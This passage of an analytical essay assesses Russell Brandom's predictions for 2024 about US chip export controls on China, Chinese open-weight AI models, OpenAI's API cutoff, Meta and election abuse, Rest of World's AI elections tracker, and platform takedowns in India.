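Workers have begun to organize. Rojas reports in *Gruelling, low-paid human work behind generative AI curtain* that Kenya's Data Labelers Association has about 800 members and has worked on a code of conduct for the industry. That is probably a small share of the country's labelers, since a reporter for 404 Media found that nearly everyone he spoke to in Kenya had done labeling or moderation or knew someone who had. The association's bigger problem is that companies can leave. Mark Graham, who directs the Fairwork project's research on working conditions, told TBIJ that moderation jobs are so easy to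 move that countries compete to offer lower wages and weaker protections. Labeling is at least as easy to move, so a code that covered only Kenya would give companies a reason to send the work elsewhere.

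## U.S. platforms, Chinese AI and Brandom's predictions for 2024

A company that can move a labeling contract to another country can also decide where people may use its models and what they may post on its platforms. Governments impose restrictions too, such as the U.S. limits on which chips go to China. *Four predictions for 2024* (2023), Rest of World's last Exporter of 2023, is Brandom's most direct account of where this was heading. He expected Meta to face an election scandal, China to fall further behind in semiconductors, online platforms to clash with India's government, and gig-work reform to stall. But Mexico and Singapore, where he saw new movements forming, both passed laws for platform workers in 2024.

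### The argument about Chinese chips

Brandom predicted that AI products would become much harder to build in China, because U.S. export controls kept the most advanced chips from Chinese companies and China's own chipmakers couldn't soon produce replacements. He expected skilled people to then leave for other fields or other countries, making the damage last for decades. He wrote that an optimist might expect Beijing to respond by funding an independent supply chain, but he did not share that optimism.

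Chips matter this much because training a large language model takes an enormous number of simple calculations. Accelerators, specialized chips designed mostly by the American company Nvidia, do many of these calculations at once. A developer with fewer or slower accelerators can still train a model, but has to wait longer or train a smaller one, and can serve fewer users afterwards.

The first claim was sound. The United States tightened its chip export rules on October 17, 2023. Goujon and Kleinhans (2023), in *All In*, thought the new rules were meant to deter leading chip firms from designing high-performance chips for China and to stop buyers from getting around the rules through other countries. Fortune's *The U.S.’s efforts to stymie Chinese chip production are not watertight* (2023) says that a month later Tencent's president, Martin Lau, reportedly said the company would have to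 seek domestic alternatives to Nvidia's H100 and H800 chips. The limits were still working in July 2026, when, according to Transformer's *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic*, a U.S. official told Congress that only a "trivial" number of Nvidia's H200 chips had gone to China under license.

The best evidence against the second claim in 2023 was Huawei's Mate 60 Pro, a phone with a Chinese-made 7-nanometer chip. The chip was more advanced than U.S. officials had wanted China to be able to make. CSIS, a Washington think tank, concluded that China was still behind the best manufacturers but that the gap had shrunk. Brandom thought such breakthroughs wouldn't change much.

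Brandom looks mostly right about the technology. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026), written for the research group Epoch AI, multiplies the performance of each company's chips by the number produced. By that measure, Huawei will produce roughly 25 times less computing power than Nvidia. Huawei plans to make each chip more powerful, connect many more chips into one system and improve the software that runs them. Somala and Bye expect large improvements by 2030 but think export controls will probably keep Huawei from catching up. Their ratio is for a single point in time, so it doesn't show whether the gap has widened since 2023, as he predicted.

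Many people who comment on this gap have a stake in it. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that China is "nanoseconds behind" in chipmaking, but he wants to sell more chips there. Chris McGuire, interviewed in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, thinks Huang is badly wrong, but he worked on technology policy at the National Security Council under President Biden, whose administration imposed the controls. The Epoch estimate is more useful than either man's opinion because readers can check the performance and production figures behind it.

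Brandom was too pessimistic about China's response. Li (2026), in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*, reported in July that domestic companies held more than half of China's AI chip market. According to figures from the market research firm IDC, cited in AdValorem's *1‑Quarter Shift* (2026), Nvidia shipped 678,000 accelerators to China in the first half of 2026, down 44% from a year earlier, while Huawei shipped 572,000, up 86%.

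Counting chips overstates Huawei's strength, because each of its chips is less powerful. If the official who spoke to Congress was right about the H200, most of the Nvidia chips in the count were presumably weaker versions too. Li's headline suggests that Chinese companies still preferred Nvidia for training their most advanced models.

Phenomenal World (2025) made the optimist's case that Brandom had rejected, arguing that the restrictions were at least as likely to have spurred Chinese innovation as to have contained it. This is hard to test because Beijing wanted its own chip industry before the controls, so some of this growth would have happened anyway. But Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market*, also attributed Nvidia's retreat to geopolitics and China's push for self-reliance, and losing access to the best foreign chips very likely helped sales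 of Chinese ones.

### Chinese models since DeepSeek

The third claim, that AI would become much harder to build in China, is the one that looks wrong in hindsight. In January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese company that few people outside the industry had heard of, released R1, an open-weight model. The attention it got caused U.S. technology stocks to lose $1 trillion in value, according to Gul (2026) in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*.

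R1 was not the best model in the world. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured an open-weight model's delay as the time from the first day a publicly available proprietary model reached the same score to the day the open model's weights became public. He used a single index of test results so that he could compare models from different years.

| Open-weight model | Developer | Days behind at release |
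|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta (U.S.) | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek (China) | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot (China) | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot (China) | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | Amazon (U.S.) | 175 |

The delay grows every day until someone releases a better open model. On December 3, 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the proprietary frontier, and Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. By this measure, China leads the United States by about three months in open-weight models but trails it by about three months overall.

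Other estimates are similar or somewhat larger. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models, put the delay at two to five months, according to *Hugging Face报告* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Transformer reported that Britain's AI Security Institute found open-weight models four to seven months behind on cybersecurity tasks, though the institute had not yet tested Kimi K3. All of these comparisons are with publicly known models, and Raschka pointed out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

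Chinese models can be only three months behind despite a 25-fold gap in chips partly because that gap is between Huawei's output and Nvidia's, and Chinese developers don't rely on Huawei alone. Transformer thought Moonshot had almost certainly trained Kimi K3 on American chips and had probably also used distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Distillation saves much of the computing that the stronger model needed. It also generally costs less to follow than to lead, because the leader has already shown which methods work. A shortage of chips may hurt more after training, when millions of people want to use the model at once.

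In *US Chip Export Controls and China's AI*, Miller (2025) judges the controls separately by their effects on China's chipmaking, the sophistication of its models and its share of the AI infrastructure market. Brandom did well on chipmaking and badly on models, because he assumed that one would follow from the other. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that controls on chips and hardware alone won't prevent China from developing advanced AI further. The controls may still have slowed China down, and Chinese models might have matched American ones by now if their developers could have bought whatever hardware they wanted.

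Brandom's claim could be literally true, since the controls probably did make it harder to build AI in China. But a reader who believed him in December 2023 would have expected fewer good AI products from China and would not have expected them to be cheap. 凤凰网 reported that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu, beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at designing a web page from a single request. Zhipu charged $4.40 per million output tokens (short pieces of text), while Anthropic charged $50. One web design test is weak evidence of how the models compare on harder work, but a price difference that large matters to a startup in a poorer country. Developers have also built more than 170,000 models on Qwen, Alibaba's open-weight family, without needing an American company's permission.

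The last claim, about an exodus of talent, is the hardest to check. Gul's contrast between three leading American developers and dozens of strong Chinese ones makes a general exodus from the field unlikely. But this evidence is indirect because it is based on the number of companies, and a country that trains as many engineers as China could lose many of them and still staff dozens of AI companies.

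### OpenAI's withdrawal from China

Six months after the predictions, Brandom wrote about China again in an issue of Exporter, this time about software instead of chips. OpenAI had never offered ChatGPT there, but Chinese developers could reach its models through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. OpenAI planned to block this access on July 9, 2024. In *OpenAI Cuts Its Last and Most Important Link to China*, Brandom (2024) argued that the API mattered more than the chatbot because companies had built other tools on it, such as apps that fill out forms or flag problems in internal data. The issue's subtitle called the decision a milestone in "the militarization of AI".

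The cutoff also gave Chinese AI companies an opening. Alibaba offered to move OpenAI's customers to its Qwen-plus model at a much lower price, according to Caixin Global's *OpenAI Enforces Harsher API Restrictions on Unsupported Countries* (2024). Lu, in *OpenAI Pulls the Plug on China*, noted that OpenAI described the cutoff as enforcing its existing list of supported countries, which also left out Hong Kong, Russia, Iran and North Korea. "Militarization" is a strong word for enforcing that list, though security was probably one reason for it.

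Some ties between U.S. AI companies and China outlasted the 2024 cutoff. In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Google had been supplying AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. OODA Loop's summary of the story, *OpenAI and Google sell AI models to blacklisted China groups*, added that OpenAI had suspended Alibaba-affiliated users the month before. The cutoff most affected developers in China without a foreign subsidiary to buy through.

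### Meta and the 2024 elections

Brandom's election prediction was about Meta more than AI. The company had laid off many of the people who deal with abuse on its platforms, and he thought it had given up much of the election work it began after the scandals of 2016. He considered this bad for the United States and worse for countries such as Pakistan and Indonesia, where Meta's staff might not understand the language or politics well enough to notice dirty tricks. He expected someone to systematically exploit one of Meta's platforms to bypass or discredit an election result, and thought WhatsApp was more likely to be used this way than Facebook or Instagram.

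Meta had no scandal of that size in 2024. The nearest case was in Romania, where the Constitutional Court annulled the first round of the presidential election in December after intelligence files described a coordinated campaign for one candidate. But that campaign ran mainly on TikTok, which is Chinese-owned, and Romania is in the European Union.

The prediction was also weakened by Brandom's own argument that nobody would be looking for abuse, since a scandal requires someone to find it. Abuse is especially hard to find on WhatsApp, where messages are encrypted and outsiders can't see what a group is sharing. So the lack of a scandal is only modest evidence that nothing bad happened. Parties certainly used the app. The Oxford Internet Institute describes how India's ruling party, the BJP, aimed WhatsApp messages at narrow groups of voters, which it could do because no Indian data law prevented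 it.

Rest of World was also collecting evidence of how people used generative AI in elections. Its 2024 AI Elections Tracker opened on April 16, 2024, with cases going back to January. Victoria Turk, the features director, who also wrote the Midjourney story, explained the method in GIJN's *How Rest of World Tracks AI Use in 2024 Elections* (2024). Contributors in different countries looked for examples, pitched them, and then reported each one, trying to find out who had made it and why, which tools they had used, and how it was spreading.

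Reporters first had to establish that AI had been used. This was often easy, because campaigns admitted it or even boasted about it. When they didn't, reporters tried detection software, which estimates how likely it is that AI made an image or recording. Turk didn't think any of these tools were foolproof, so her team also asked researchers and local fact-checkers. They checked whether a speaker's mouth matched the sound, and used ordinary reporting to find out whether the people in a video had been in that place at that time. The team could update an entry when new facts came out, and it planned to save copies of the material in case platforms deleted it.

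Much of what they found was not disinformation. The party of former Pakistani prime minister Imran Khan used AI to give supporters a video speech from him while he was in prison. The opposition in Belarus created a candidate powered by ChatGPT that could answer questions that might have put a real opponent in danger. They also found hostile fakes, such as an altered image on X of the Mexican candidate Xóchitl Gálvez waving her country's flag upside down.

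Researchers can use a list like this to see what people tried, but not how many votes they changed. The tracker's introduction, quoted in beSpacific's *2024 Election Trackers*, says that it recorded "the most noteworthy incidents", so dull or unnoticed cases are missing. A country with more contributors will tend to have more entries, and material on public platforms is easier to find than messages on WhatsApp. Even a complete list would leave out who saw each item and how they would have voted otherwise. To estimate that, researchers would have to compare people who saw a fake with similar people who didn't. DGAP's *AI/Democracy Initiative*, a German project that also collected incidents, defends the approach because cases covered by the media are arguably the most influential. That is plausible for public debate but less so for rumors in private groups.

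Later reviews mostly agree that the worst fears did not come true. A commentary in The Japan Times (2025) concluded that AI disinformation had spread but had not substantially destabilized democracy. It suggested that users may have become more discerning and that platforms and fact-checkers may have done better than before, which is the opposite of what Brandom expected from Meta. The Ash Center's *The apocalypse that wasn’t* was more critical of Meta. It described AI as a promising way to moderate more languages than human teams can, but concluded that Meta's systems still needed a lot of work to be fair and effective. These reviews therefore support Brandom's account of weak language coverage more than his forecast.

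AI-generated content can also do serious harm and drive people out of politics without changing any votes. International IDEA's *Artificial Intelligence and Information Integrity* looked at the 2024 elections in Brazil and Mexico and found that people had used AI to make degrading and non-consensual content, aimed disproportionately at women and LGBTQIA+ candidates.

### Platforms and the Indian government

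A week before the predictions, Brandom wrote an Exporter essay about Facebook in India, which Rest of World also published on its site. Facebook restricted more than 10,000 items there in the first half of 2023, ten times as many as in the previous six months. New rules let a ministry send takedown orders directly and let users appeal a platform's decision to government committees. Apar Gupta, who runs India's Internet Freedom Foundation, told Brandom that a substantial amount of content questioning the government was no longer available in India. Brandom described moderators changing their standards to avoid friction and users learning not to post.

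He then predicted a public fight on the scale of Apple's refusal in 2016 to help the FBI unlock an iPhone. The essay was more accurate than this prediction, because a company that adapts quietly has little reason to fight in public. X sued the Indian government over its takedown system, but not until March 2025, and lost in the Karnataka High Court that September.

### How far the reporting left Silicon Valley behind

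The election tracker is the best evidence that Rest of World moved beyond the Silicon Valley-centred account. It excluded North America and Western Europe and relied on journalists who knew the local language and politics. A newsroom that began with American worries about deepfakes might have missed the Belarusian candidate or classed Khan's speech as deception. Brandom's India essay also treated Facebook's approach to free speech as a set of American ideas built into a U.S. company's product, rather than as the natural state of the internet. Rest of World's reporting also challenged the view that American companies stand for openness and Chinese ones for control. On the day Brandom's issue on OpenAI came out, it ran a story by Joanna Chiu on research that found Microsoft's Bing censored more severely in China than Chinese companies did.

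International IDEA's *The Election Year 2024 and Tech Policy Around the World* (2025) also looked outside the West, drawing lessons for European Union officials from elections in other regions. Advice on technology policy more often goes from the EU to those regions.

The first objection to Brandom's predictions is that the main actors in them are American. Meta causes the election scandal, while Pakistan and Indonesia are places where it could happen. Washington decides what Chinese companies can build, and Brandom doesn't name a single Chinese AI developer. He measures China by its distance from the American frontier. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) has criticized analysts who spend years looking for a single variable to determine which of the two countries leads in AI. Brandom let one variable, access to chips, decide the outcome, though he wasn't comparing the countries in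 quite the same way.

Exporter's focus on American companies probably made Brandom's forecast about China worse. In his defense, Exporter was supposed to be about those companies, and the export controls did shape what Chinese developers could buy. A reporter who had spent that autumn with engineers at DeepSeek or Alibaba would have heard about the chip shortage and also seen how they were getting around it. The tracker had people in that position in many of the countries it covered, but Brandom based his prediction about China on what he could see from the American side.
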